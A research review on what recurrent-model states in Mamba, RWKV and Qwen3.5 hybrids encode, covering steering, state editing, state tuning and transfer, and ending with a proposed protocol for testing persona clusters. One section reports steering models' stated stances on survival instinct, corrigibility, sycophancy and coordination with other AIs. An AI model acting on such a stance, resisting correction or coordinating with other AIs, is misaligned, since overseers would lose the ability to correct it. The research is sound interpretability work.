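Researchers found that three consecutive Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5-9B pass the next attention layer information about which list entry to look up. To test whether the states of these layers hold this information, they used two prompts with the same list but different questions. They ran both prompts up to the second-last token, copied the three states from one run into the other, and let the model process the last token. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the prompt the states came from.

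Copying the states of either of two other groups of recurrent layers never had this effect, and neither did replacing the three layers' input at the last token while leaving their states alone. The target was therefore in the states of those three layers.

Both prompts contain all eight keys, so a record of which words had appeared could not distinguish them. The states must also reflect which key the prompt asks about. This result calls for some caution because the researchers began the model's answer with "The value of mango is", which puts the key just before the point where they copied the states. But other recurrent layers had processed the same words, and copying their states did not redirect the answer.

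Zeng and colleagues also found that the target's location varies with model size. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single group of layers could redirect the answer, but transplanting the outputs of five groups together did so in 98% of cases. A persona might be hard to find in any one layer of a large model, even if it is clear from all the layers together.

### Would these methods show a persona?

These studies mostly found words, entities and associations in recurrent states, along with intermediate results and features of the local text. None of them gave a recurrent model a role to play or compared operating modes. The retrieval target is probably the closest to an operating mode, because it depends on what the prompt asks the model to do. But it specifies which item to fetch, and the task was the same every time.

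Wang and Reid did run one test of whether an instruction affects what a state holds. They told models to concentrate on a concept or to suppress it, and checked whether the concept was among the lens's top five words. For Mamba-2's state, it was there in 15% of cases with an instruction to focus, 17% with an instruction to suppress and 20% in a control condition. The instruction made no useful difference. For a 27-billion-parameter transformer, they quote 38%, 7% and 7% from their earlier work. (Wang and Reid also edited states along the lens's directions, which tests whether the model uses what the lens finds.)

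The Mamba models were small and not trained to follow instructions, so this doesn't show that recurrent states can't reflect instructions. In such models, a word may be readable in the state only because it, or something related to it, came up in the text.

The Jacobian lens has revealed signs of a role in trained assistants, though only in the residual streams of transformers. Gurnee and colleagues found that "fictional" appeared in the readout when Anthropic's Claude played another character. They also found that training a model as an assistant made the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy, appear in the readout while the model was still processing the user's message. At least some aspects of a role can therefore appear in the readout as words that aren't in the prompt.

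The same approach could work on recurrent states, but finding "poet" in the state after the prompt "act as a poet" would be no more informative than finding "Tokyo" after a list that contains it. Related words that the prompt never uses, as with Seattle, would be better evidence. Other aspects of a persona, such as a formal tone, may not correspond to any single word.

A clear readout would also leave open whether states form clusters. The lens reduces each layer's state in Mamba-2 to a vector of 2,560 numbers, far fewer than the state contains. Two states can therefore both yield "poet" and still be far apart in directions the lens ignores. Nobody seems to have checked whether states that yield the same word lie closer to one another than to other states.

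## Does changing the state change what the model does?

Reading "poet" out of a recurrent state, or finding that poets' prompts leave similar states, does not show whether this information affects what the model writes. Testing that requires changing the state while keeping the input text the same. Moving the state towards "poet" should make the output more like a poet's, and a random change of the same size should not have the same effect.

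Zeng and colleagues' transplants pass this kind of test because they redirected a model to a different list entry. A persona is much broader than a list entry, and the experiments that come closest to targeting a persona use other methods.

### Adding a vector to the state

Paulo and colleagues adapted a method for steering transformers to recurrent states. For a behaviour $z$, the steering vector for one layer is

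$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \neg z]$$

which is the layer's average state over texts that show the behaviour, minus its average over texts that don't. Suppose two texts that show it leave the states (2, 1) and (4, 1), and two that don't leave (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the vector is (2, −1). The researchers multiplied the vector by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and added the result to the state while the model ran.

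The researchers used questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They presented each question once with each answer filled in and recorded the hidden state at the answer letter. The seven behaviours were coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, a preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. The models were Mamba 2.8b and RWKV-v5 7b, which the researchers had fine-tuned on chat data.

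Steering the state changed both models' answers modestly. Steering Mamba's residual stream changed the probability of an answer by at most 0.15, and also steering the state generally added little. For every behaviour, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Paulo and colleagues explain this by suggesting that steering the residual stream already alters the state. A limit on how far the answers can move would produce the same pattern.

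These results measure a model's statements about what it would do. Its actual behaviour may differ, as Kocielnik and colleagues found in their study of risk-taking.

Paulo and colleagues also steered the 7-billion-parameter RWKV model's free writing. They subtracted the state left by "Write in English" from the state left by "Use French", and added half the difference to the model's state once, just before it responded to "Tell me a story about dogs". The model wrote in French about a dog. When they added the full difference between "Write about hate" and "Write about love", it wrote about sullen, unfriendly dogs with scorched fur.

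One addition can have a lasting effect because the state carries it forward. If $V$ is the added matrix, the next update of that layer gives

$$(S_t + V)A_{t+1} + v_{t+1}k_{t+1}^\top = S_{t+1} + V A_{t+1}$$

if the inputs stay the same. The addition then fades at the same rate as everything else in the state. Even if it fades quickly, the model reads its own output, and a story that starts in French will probably continue in French. The sample therefore shows that the state can start a change of language, but not that the state keeps it going.

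The French story is good evidence of causal use, because the added vector is exactly the difference between the states that the two instructions produced. Adding it in effect gave the model an instruction that wasn't in the text. But like a persona vector, this result isn't evidence of clusters.

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also describe their method as steering, but use it to raise benchmark scores rather than to produce a trait. In one layer of Mamba-130M, they multiplied 435 of 768 "activation subspaces" by 5 and another 155 by 2. They applied the same procedure to other models and report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. Since 768 is also the width of the model's residual stream, the method probably acts on the layer's activations rather than on the much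 larger recurrent state. The results are also hard to reconcile, because the main comparison shows the largest gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while a separate table for that test gives 72.5% both with and without steering.

### Putting a word into the state

Wang and Reid used the directions found by their Jacobian lens to replace one concept with another. If $x$ is the state, $a$ is the direction for the old concept and $b$ is the direction for the new one (both of length 1), the edited state is

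$$x' = x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

They call this sign-guarded steering because the absolute value keeps the edit pushing towards the new concept. Suppose that $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $x = (-2, 1)$. The edited state is $(-4, 3)$, so the coordinate for the new concept rises from 1 to 3. Without the absolute value, the edited state would be $(0, -1)$, and that coordinate would fall.

They applied the edit at every token of the prompt, in the middle half of the model's layers, and ran two main tests:

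- **Saying the concept.** The prompt asks the model to name a country, for example, and it would normally answer "Canada". The edit replaces Canada with Brazil. It succeeds if "Brazil", which started outside the model's ten likeliest next tokens, enters the top five.
- **Using the concept.** Answering the question requires an intermediate step that the prompt doesn't name, such as Brazil. The edit replaces Brazil with Mexico, and succeeds if the model gives the answer that fits Mexico, in this case "Spanish".

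| Model | Says it: state edited | Says it: state and residual stream edited | Uses it: state edited | Uses it: state and residual stream edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 290 of 446 | 426 of 446 | 1 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 258 of 335 | 333 of 335 | 2 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 662 of 728 | 677 of 728 | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 489 of 621 | 621 of 621 | 5 of 90 | 1 of 90 |

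The first test worked very well. Random edits of the same size to Mamba-2's state never succeeded, and neither did the same edit in reverse, so the direction matters. The type of edit matters too. When Wang and Reid swapped the state's coordinates along the two directions, only 1 of 335 trials succeeded. They did not match the size of the swap to that of sign-guarded steering, so steering may have done better partly because it changed the state more. When they limited steering to a small fixed size, the new word reached the top five in only 49 trials, although it moved up the ranking in 332.

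The second test mostly failed, often because the model output the new concept instead of answering the question. One question asked for a first name, and its answer depended on the concept Einstein. After an edit from Einstein to Newton in both the state and the residual stream, the correct answer was "Isaac", but all four models output "Newton". Mamba-3 made this kind of error in 74 of 90 trials.

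The lens finds the direction for "Newton" by measuring which changes to the state make the model more likely to say that word, so a push along it should make the model say "Newton". For the model to say "Isaac", later layers would have to take Newton as an input and look up his first name. A strong push towards the word may override that step, though Wang and Reid do not establish the cause.

Mamba-3's 16 successes are a stronger result than they first appear, because the unedited model answered only 27 of the 90 original questions correctly. Random edits of the same size succeeded only once, on a question where the unedited model already met the criterion. In one trial, an edit to the state replaced an elephant with a snake, and the model correctly changed its answer to "tongue". When Wang and Reid also edited the residual stream, the model answered "snake" instead. In a separate run with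 84 questions and an edit that omitted the absolute value, changing only the state redirected 14 of the 29 answers that Mamba-3 had originally got right. Mamba-3 therefore seems to use some of the concepts in its state when it answers questions.

The evidence for Mamba-2 is much weaker, although its state gave the clearest readings under the lens. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the most prominent lens directions from the state at each token, in every layer of the middle half of the model. All 37 previously correct answers stayed the same. The model may have had another copy of the information in its residual stream, or it may never have needed those parts of the state.

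In another experiment, the researchers inserted a word into the state at eight times the usual size of the activations. They then asked the model what the injected thought was about and supplied the start of a reply saying that it had detected one. Nemotron named the word in 93 of 99 trials, Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99, and Mamba-1 in none. Even with an insertion this large, models evidently differ a lot in how easily a concept gets from the state to the output.

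An edit towards "poet" could fail in the same way as the edit towards Newton. The model might become more likely to output the word "poet" without writing verse more often or any better. The edit would still pass a persona test that only checks for the role's name in the output.

### Training the starting state

A recurrent model's state normally starts at zero. State tuning replaces the zeros with numbers learned from examples, while the model's weights stay fixed. RWKV's *State Tuning Tutorial* describes the method as equivalent to "the most thorough" kind of prompt tuning (learning an artificial prompt).

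Everything a purely recurrent model retains from a prompt is in its state, so a model started from a saved copy of that state continues exactly as if it had just read the prompt. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models* (2024) proves a version of this for S4, a forerunner of Mamba. For any prefix, some starting state makes the S4 layer produce the same outputs as the prefix would.

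Training can also reach states that no prompt would leave. For example, a short prompt limits the rank of each head's state, but a trained starting state has no such limit. A state trained to make the model write like a poet could therefore lie far from the states that poet-persona prompts leave. Training such a state would show that a state can make the model write this way, but not whether the prompts' states form a cluster.

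The GitHub post *Can RWKV state encode abstract behavioral dispositions?* makes the most direct claim about personas. Its author, who is building an AI agent called Cophy, reports that state tuning "reliably transfers style/tone but cannot inject specific facts", and proposes that a trained state could hold lasting dispositions, such as a preference for formal language or a habit of admitting uncertainty.

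This evidence is thin because the post gives no data, model size or examples. The author says tests of three dispositions (being concise, expressing uncertainty and putting honesty first) are still running, and leaves open whether such dispositions survive long conversations and adversarial prompts.

The claim about facts can't be right as a general limit on states. After processing "my creator is X", a model can usually produce X when asked who created it, and that answer can only come from its state. Starting the model from a copy of that state would give it the fact. If state tuning does fail to teach facts, the cause is more likely to be the training or the fading of the starting state. Nearly every word of a training text reflects its tone and so helps to teach it, but a fact may affect only one or two words.

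*S0 Tuning* (Young, 2026) gives much better measurements, though for programming and mathematics rather than style. Young trained the starting states of the 24 recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid model, on about 48 correct solutions to programming problems. The model's score on 84 other problems rose from 48.8% to 72.2%, compared with 61.5% for LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights. In FalconH1-7B, which combines Mamba-2 with attention, the trained state raised the score from 40.5% to 71.8%, about the same as LoRA. The gains on two sets of mathematics problems were only 4.8 and 2.8 percentage points, and a test of writing database queries showed no gain.

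It seems unlikely that 48 examples taught the model to program. Before tuning, the larger Qwen3.5-9B scored only 32.1%, less than the 4B model, which Young attributes to switching off the models' step-by-step reasoning. After tuning, the 9B model scored 76.1%, so it probably could already program and the new state helped it respond suitably. Young also found that in 23 of 27 problems that the 4B model solved only after tuning, the new answer differed from the old one at the first character. This would fit a change of operating mode, such as starting with code instead of an explanation, although Young doesn't test that reading.

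Young found that the starting state's direct influence on predictions fell to 0.03% by the end of the prompt, on a relative measure. This is hard to reconcile with the 23 answers, because the prediction at the end of the prompt determines the first character. Young attributes this to a small remaining bias that was just large enough to change the first character. The model then continues from different text, so little further influence from the starting state may be needed.

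If fading were a serious problem, adding a learned vector to the state at every token should help. *State-offset Tuning* (2025) did this with Mamba-130M and averaged 78.5 on seven language-understanding tasks, compared with 77.4 for training only the starting state. In a repeat of the programming test, Young found gains of 27.1 points with this method and 23.5 with the starting state. But these tasks mostly need short answers, while a persona has to last for a whole conversation.

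*State Tuning* (2025) presents four variants of the method for RWKV-7 as tools for rapid, task-specific customisation. Young also cites uses outside text, where trained starting states help to clone voices and fill in missing music. Voice cloning is a matter of style, so it gives the GitHub post some indirect support.

### Averaging states

Pióro and colleagues tested whether Mamba-2.8b could use the task states they had collected from it. They split 32 examples of a task into separate lists, ran the model on each list, averaged the final states and started the model from the average. This worked about as well as reading all 32 examples in one sequence, or slightly better, when each list had four examples, but it worked poorly when each had only one.

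They then gave the model a few examples of a task, found the most similar state in their library and averaged it with the model's current state. This improved the model's answers, especially when it had seen only a few examples, so the task information in these states affects what the model does. But the states also contain traces of the examples themselves, so the gain could come from having more examples in memory rather than from a general representation of the task.

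Averaging two states can work even if states don't form clusters. The readout $o_t = S_t q_t$ is linear, so for any given query, the averaged state returns the average of the two states' separate readouts. The average of two very different states can therefore give useful results in one layer, as long as their contents don't conflict.

The most interesting result came from a weighted average of two states, one from counting in English up to fourteen and the other from translating English words into French. Starting from this average, the model continued with "quinze", French for fifteen. The state seems to have supplied both the task and the language. A persona and an operating mode might combine in the same way. But this is one example, it needed a particular weighting, and Pióro and colleagues give no figures on how often such mixtures work.

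An average also ignores the order of the texts. For a single layer, there is an exact way to join two pieces of text that the model has read separately. If $S^{(1)}$ and $S^{(2)}$ are the states they leave, and the second piece consists of tokens $k+1$ to $t$, the state after reading both in order is

$$S_t = S^{(2)} + S^{(1)} A_{k+1} A_{k+2} \cdots A_t$$

The formula fades the first state exactly as reading the second piece would have done. In a model with many layers, the formula is only approximate, because the upper layers' inputs depend on what the lower layers read from their states, and those readouts would have been different if the model had read the first piece before the second. Pióro and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 news texts by joining two 100-token pieces and predicting the next 100 tokens. It gave better predictions than plain averaging or the second piece alone,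 but worse ones than reading both pieces in order.

A persona prompt followed by a conversation is also two pieces of text. Adding the prompt's state after the conversation could restore some of the persona, but not the effect the persona would have had on how the model processed the conversation.

### Moving a state to another model

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond K/V Caches*, transferred states from one Qwen3.5 model to a larger one so that the larger model could continue without rereading the text. These models are hybrids, so the researchers had to convert the attention caches and some short-term buffers as well as the recurrent states. Each recurrent state in the larger model is a learned weighted combination of states from four layers of the smaller one, sometimes with a small correction. They tuned the conversion by checking how well the larger model continued the text.

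After a transfer from the 4B model, the 27B model kept an average of 89.9% of its normal score on five benchmarks. After a transfer from the 9B model, it kept 94.1%. The second figure is probably less precise, because the accuracies behind it are consistent with samples of about 192 questions on four of the benchmarks, and some of those accuracies are impossible with the full test sets that the paper describes.

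A fairly simple conversion can therefore transfer much of what one model has read to another, which suggests that models in this family organise their states in related ways. In an earlier version of the method, the recurrent states mattered more than the attention caches. Cai and colleagues replaced parts of the converted memory with what the 27B model would have computed itself, then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the model's normal ones. Correct recurrent states cut the divergence from 0.59 to 0.10, while correct attention caches cut it only to 0.34.

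In another experiment, the researchers adjusted the converted recurrent states to bring them numerically closer to those the target would have had. The relative error fell from 1.01 to 0.28, but the model's predictions got slightly worse, as the divergence rose from 0.65 to 0.69. The test used only 32 documents, and the researchers call it exploratory. Still, a state that is much closer to the right one by ordinary distance can work less well. Silhouette scores and nearest neighbours also rely on ordinary distance, so tight persona clusters might correspond poorly to what the model does.

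Cai and colleagues tested general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. They didn't test whether a model that takes over a conversation also adopts the role the first model was playing.

### Words, tone or personas?

Wang and Reid's edits concern single words and concepts. The French story is evidence about language, and the story about hateful dogs is evidence about subject and mood. The desert in the text Xiao produced from a generated state is at most evidence about topic. The states trained for programming may have changed the model's operating mode.

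Paulo and colleagues printed several more dog stories that come closer to showing a persona. Steering towards extremely formal language produced an ornate tale about a royal healer, and steering the other way produced a chatty children's story. When steered with the difference between text-message style and novel style, the model wrote a cheerful post with hashtags, and at double strength it wrote only "U ok?"

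The best candidate for a persona came from the difference between the states for "You aggressively lecture the user" and "You are friendly". The story began "Listen up, little chumps" and became a rant by a busy dog who wanted some peace. More than the vocabulary changed, because the model stayed hostile for several sentences and adopted a speaker to match. The prompt asked only for a story about dogs, so the change came entirely from the state.

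This example is also a single sample, with no count of how often the steering worked, and the instruction describes a manner of speaking more than a character. A role such as nutritionist or Linux terminal also has its own knowledge, goals and response format, and nobody seems to have produced such a role by editing a recurrent state.

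## How would a sound test be built, step by step?

Xiao studied roles without controls, Pióro and colleagues compared full states but only for simple tasks, and Paulo and colleagues changed what a model wrote but reported only single samples. One experiment on one graphics card could address all three gaps. The protocol below is a proposal that nobody seems to have run. Its sizes, such as 12 roles and 360 prompts, are reasonable but can be changed.

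Whoever runs the test should write down the main choices in advance. With dozens of layers, several reading positions and any number of clusters to try, some combination will probably look good by chance.

### Choosing the model and the state

RWKV-7 is a good choice because it has no attention cache that could also hold the role. The 0.1B version is too weak to play most roles. Peng and colleagues released four general-purpose models, the largest with 2.9 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 6 GB.

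Saving the state of every layer adds little overhead, but the main analysis should focus on one layer. That layer can be chosen in a pilot that uses different roles from the main test.

Researchers can read a state before or after the model updates it for the current token. Wang and Reid read it afterwards and found that reading it before gave similar results, except for typo correction, where the token at which they read the state also wrote the correction into it. The same check makes sense here, because if roles are visible only after the last update, the state had not been storing them in a readable form.

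Heads need scaling, because ordinary distance gives most weight to the heads that vary most. If two states differ by 10 in one head and by 1 in another, the first head supplies 100 of the 101 units of squared distance. For each head:

1. Divide each prompt's matrix by its own length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). RWKV-7 normalises what a head returns, so it largely ignores this length.
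2. Subtract the head's average matrix over all the prompts.
3. Divide by the head's root-mean-square distance from that average.

Every head then contributes equally to the total variation. The scaling also amplifies heads that hardly vary, so the unscaled results are worth reporting too.

Every prompt should end with the same sentence, such as "The conversation starts now." The main measurement is the hidden state at the last token of that sentence. The second is the hidden state after the model has also read a neutral 200-token passage, which is the same for every prompt. Clusters that appear only in the first measurement may be a short-lived trace of the instruction.

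### Writing the prompts

The prompts combine every role with every topic and every wording:

| Category | Roles |
|---|---|
| Technical | database administrator, network engineer, security analyst |
| Creative | storyteller, poet, screenwriter |
| Advisory | dietitian, personal trainer, career counsellor |
| Teaching | history teacher, philosophy teacher, language tutor |

The six topics could be bread, sleep, trains, money, gardens and the sea. Three of the five wordings name the role ("Act as a poet. The user wants to talk about trains.") and two only describe it ("You write verse for a living"). All five should be about the same length. With 12 roles, this gives 12 × 6 × 5 = 360 prompts, or 30 per role.

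Crossing the three in this way keeps topic and wording from explaining a difference between roles.

### Checking that the model plays the role

Lu and colleagues averaged only the responses in which the model played the role, so they could use roles it rarely played. In this test the states come from the prompts, so the model needs to play the role most of the time.

One way to check is to ask five fixed questions after each prompt, which gives 150 answers per role. A judge sees each answer with any role names removed and picks one of the 12 roles. Random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. A role passes if the judge picks it for at least half of its answers. The researchers have to choose replacements for failed roles before anyone looks at the states, or they could favour roles that happen to group well.

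The judge may also attribute any answer about the sea to a poet. Thirty extra prompts that assign no role would show how often this happens.

### Nearest neighbours across wordings and topics

The test compares each state only with states that differ from it in both wording and topic. There are 4 × 5 × 12 = 240 of these, of which 20 share its role. The score is how often the nearest one has the same role, and the chance level is 20/240, or 8.3%.

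The two rows of points on squared paper show why this restriction helps. Suppose each row is a role and each of the four horizontal positions is a topic. Each point's nearest neighbour is in the other row, 1 unit away, so plain agreement on role is 0%. If the neighbour must have a different topic, the nearest one is always in the same row, 4 units away, compared with 4.12 units for the nearest in the other row, so agreement is 100%.

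For categories, it is best to also exclude states with the same role, because otherwise two poet prompts would count as evidence that creative roles belong together. This exclusion leaves 220 candidates, of which 40 share the category, so chance is 18.2%.

Chance is harder to guess when groups are unequal. Xiao's appendix has categories of 7, 5, 6 and 5 prompts. If a random neighbour is drawn for each prompt, the expected agreement is

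$$\frac{7 \times 6 + 5 \times 4 + 6 \times 5 + 5 \times 4}{23 \times 22} = \frac{112}{506} \approx 22\%$$

Each measure needs its own chance level, even on the same data. Another prompt picked at random has a 27% chance of sharing a given prompt's category if that category is the largest, and 18% if it is the smallest. A classifier that always guessed the largest category would be right for 7 of the 23 prompts, or 30%.

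The same split works for classifiers. For each of the 30 combinations of wording and topic, a classifier is trained on the 240 states that share neither that wording nor that topic, then tested on the 12 states with that combination. Each state is therefore tested once. The test should use both a linear classifier and one that allows curved boundaries.

### How much of the variation is due to the role?

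Every state's nearest neighbours can share its role even when roles account for very little of the distance between states. A variance partition measures how much of that distance roles account for.

*A new method for non-parametric multivariate analysis of variance* (Anderson, 2001) calculates it from distances alone. This works because the sum of squared distances from a set of points to their average equals the sum of squared distances between all pairs, divided by the number of points. For four points in one row on squared paper, the squared distances between pairs add up to 320. Dividing by 4 gives 80, which is also the sum of the squared distances to the average.

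Variation within the two rows adds up to 160 units, out of a total of 162 for all eight points. The role therefore accounts for 2 units, or 1.2%, and the topic for the other 98.8%. Once the topic's share is removed, however, the role accounts for all the remaining variation.

With 360 prompts, the calculation gives separate shares for role, topic and wording, plus a remainder that includes any interactions between them. Even in random data, a factor with $g$ groups would get an average share of $(g-1)/359$, which is 3.1% for role, 1.4% for topic and 1.1% for wording. Only the excess over these figures is evidence of an effect.

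The role's share also splits into differences between categories and differences between roles within a category. If the categories were arbitrary, they would receive 3/11 of it on average. Suppose the role's share is 20% of the total, of which 8 points lie between categories and 12 within them. Arbitrary categories would get about 5.5 points, so 8 is suggestive. A suitable test statistic divides each part by its number of independent comparisons:

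$$F = \frac{8/3}{12/8} \approx 1.8$$

Arbitrary categories would give a value of around 1.

Anderson's test assumes that the groups are similarly spread out. If creative roles scatter more than technical ones, that difference could affect the result, so the spread of each group belongs in the report.

### Do clusters found without labels match the roles?

K-means can divide the 360 states into 12 clusters without using the role labels. The Rand index then compares the clusters with the roles across every pair of states. A pair counts as agreement if its two states are together in both groupings or apart in both.

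Suppose six states have roles AAABBB, and the clusters are the first two states and the last four. Of the 15 pairs of states, four are together in both groupings and six are apart in both, so the Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67.

That sounds better than it is, because random groupings also agree on many pairs. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, give the usual correction, the adjusted Rand index:

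$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\mathrm{RI} - E}{1 - E}, \qquad E = P_1P_2 + (1-P_1)(1-P_2)$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are the shares of pairs that each grouping puts in the same group, and $E$ is the average Rand index when labels are shuffled and group sizes stay the same. In the example, $P_1$ is 6/15, $P_2$ is 7/15 and $E$ is 0.51, so the adjusted index is only 0.32, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

The correction matters even more with 12 roles, because nearly all pairs of states have different roles, and 12 random clusters of 30 states each would already have a Rand index of 0.85.

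The adjusted index also penalises splitting a role across clusters. This can happen even in a well-organised network. The networks that Muškardin and colleagues constructed to imitate automata form several clusters for each automaton state. If each role formed two clusters of 15 states, the index would be 0.63, even though no cluster mixed roles. *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* (Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson, 2026) describes a hierarchical version that equals 1 whenever one grouping subdivides the other. Reporting both versions would distinguish split roles from mixed ones.

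A score of zero on the adjusted index also does not always represent chance agreement. Gates and Ahn point out that k-means fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes, while the usual correction treats the sizes as fixed. They show that changing the chance model can change which clusterings look most similar. A small difference in the index between a trained and an untrained model could therefore depend on which correction is used.

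Categories raise a bigger problem. Suppose k-means finds four clusters, each made up of three complete roles grouped without regard to category. Because all the prompts for a role stay together in both groupings, the adjusted index averages 0.27. Someone who took 0 as the chance level would wrongly conclude that the roles were organised by category. Lippitt and colleagues stress that the chance model has to suit the context, so here it should move whole roles.

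### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how easily chance could produce a result. The researcher shuffles the labels, recalculates the score and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of label arrangements, including the real one, that score at least as well as the real one.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend calculating it as

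$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

where $m$ is the number of random shuffles and $b$ is the number that do at least as well as the real labels. If none of 999 shuffles does, $p$ is 0.001. The common shortcut $b/m$ would give 0, although the real arrangement is itself one of the possibilities.

What to shuffle depends on the question:

- **Do states group by role?** Shuffle the 12 role labels separately within each combination of topic and wording. Topic and wording then stay exactly as they were. There are far too many arrangements to try them all, so 9,999 random ones will do.
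- **Do roles group by category?** Move each role to a new category together with all 30 of its prompts.

For the second question, Anderson's formula gives the number of ways to divide 12 roles into 4 groups of 3:

$$\frac{12!}{4!\,(3!)^4} = 15{,}400$$

A computer can score all 15,400 possible groupings. If the real categories score best, $p$ is 1/15,400, or about 0.00006, the lowest possible value. If 76 other groupings score at least as high, $p$ is 77/15,400, or 0.005.

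### Why 360 prompts are not 360 pieces of evidence

The test shuffles the 12 roles rather than the 360 prompts because 30 prompts about poets mostly provide information about poets, and little about whether creative roles in general have similar states.

Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example with two rats, each measured ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027 for the hypothesis that the rats came from a population with an average of 50. Treating them correctly as two rats gives 0.287. The rats did come from such a population, so the first p-value was badly misleading.

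The same error would be severe here. Suppose that each state is reduced to a single number, that two prompts for the same role have a correlation of 0.3, and that the categories make no difference. The variance of a category's average is then

$$1 + (30 - 1) \times 0.3 = 9.7$$

times what it would be with independent prompts. For comparing categories, the 360 prompts are worth about 37 independent ones. With normally distributed data, an ordinary analysis of variance that ignored the roles would report $p < 0.05$ in more than 85% of such experiments, when it should do so in 5%. Full states with thousands of numbers could make this even worse.

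The choice of statistic can prevent many of the false positives that come from shuffling single observations. Anderson and ter Braak (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Multi-Factorial Analysis of Variance*, simulated designs with this nested structure. They used a statistic that, like the $F$ above, compared the variation between categories with the variation between roles. Shuffling single observations raised its false-positive rate only when the data were extremely skewed, and then from 5% to about 7%. Nearest-neighbour agreement and the adjusted Rand index lack this protection, so tests that use them have to keep each role's observations together when shuffling.

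PRIMER-e's *1.24 Exchangeable units*, from a statistics manual, gives the practical rule that the term in the denominator of $F$ determines what to shuffle. In the test for categories, the denominator is the variation between roles, so the roles are the units to shuffle.

Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) confirm in *Multi-level block permutation* that moving dependent observations as blocks can avoid false positives, but they note that such restrictions may make real effects harder to detect. More prompts per role won't solve this, because the number of possible groupings depends on the number of roles. Two categories of three roles each allow only 10 groupings, so $p$ can never be below 0.1. A fourth role in each category raises the number of groupings to 35 and lowers the minimum $p$ to about 0.03. Any extra effort should therefore go into adding roles.

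Testing many layers or heads also produces false positives. The smallest RWKV-7 has 144 heads, and about seven would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. One remedy is to apply each shuffle to all the heads at once and record only the highest score. The best head's score on the unshuffled data must then exceed the highest scores from the shuffles.

### Moving a state from one role to another

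None of these measures shows whether the model uses the role information. For that, the experiment has to change the state. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average states for two roles, the edit is

$$s' = s + \mu_B - \mu_A$$

The averages should come from prompts with four of the wordings, and the edit should be tested on prompts with the fifth. Because every role has the same topics and wordings, the average effects of topic and wording cancel in the difference between two roles' averages. The edit uses the original, unscaled states and changes every layer once, at the end of the prompt. The model then answers a question that doesn't mention either role.

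Each edited answer needs three comparisons:

- **A random direction.** Wang and Reid used three random directions for each of their main edits and matched their size at every place they edited. Matching the size within each head would do the same here.
- **A move between two unrelated roles**, scaled to the same size. This is a stricter control, because a random direction may be unlike anything the model normally encounters. If any realistic change of role makes answers sound more like a poet's, this comparison will reveal it.
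- **A complete replacement** with a state from a prompt for role B, including the small vectors that RWKV-7 keeps from the previous token. The model then continues as if it had read that prompt, so this shows the most that the edit could achieve.

There are 132 ordered pairs of different roles. With six topics and four versions of each answer, the model writes 3,168 answers.

The scoring should be blind. A script removes role names from the answers and puts them in random order. The judge sees the question and the answer, but not the prompt or the type of edit, and picks one of the 12 roles or "none". Removing the names guards against the failure that Wang and Reid saw, where a model wrote out the inserted concept instead of using it. The judge should also mark broken text, since a large edit may stop the model from writing sensibly.

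A second judge can score a sample of the answers. Lippitt and colleagues describe Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement between judges for chance, as the adjusted Rand index does for groupings. If two judges agree on 70% of the answers and would agree on 8.3% by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.083)/(1 − 0.083), or 0.67.

The main result is how much more often the judge picks role B after the real edit than after the unrelated one. Answers for the same role are not independent, so the 3,168 answers should first be averaged by target role. An improvement for 11 of the 12 targets would be more convincing than a large average that comes from two of them.

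### Which outcome supports which claim?

"Yes" in the table means the outcome supports the claim for these roles and this model, provided it also passes the relevant permutation test or beats the control edits.

| Outcome | Decodable | Linearly separable | Clustered | Causally used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier predicts roles above 8.3% for new wordings and topics | Yes | No | No | No |
| A linear classifier makes no errors on them | Yes | Yes | No | No |
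| Nearest neighbours across wordings and topics share a role far more than 8.3% of the time | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| K-means clusters match the roles | Yes | Only if the match is perfect | Yes | No |
| The role's share of the variance is well above 3.1% | Partly | No | No | No |
| The edit moves answers towards the target role more than the control edits do | No | No | No | Yes |

Finding that a state's nearest neighbours in other topics share its role is only partial evidence of clustering, because restricting the search to other topics can reveal groups that k-means would miss, as in the two rows of points. K-means might also find these groups if each topic's average state were subtracted first. That would show that roles form clusters once the topic is known, which is less useful to someone monitoring a model whose topics are not known in advance.

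The grouping and decoding measures also need the usual baselines: word counts, sentence embeddings and several untrained copies of the model. The category tests also help to rule out an effect of wording. States could group perfectly by role just because each role has its own vocabulary, even if the states for poets were no closer to those for storytellers than to those for network engineers.
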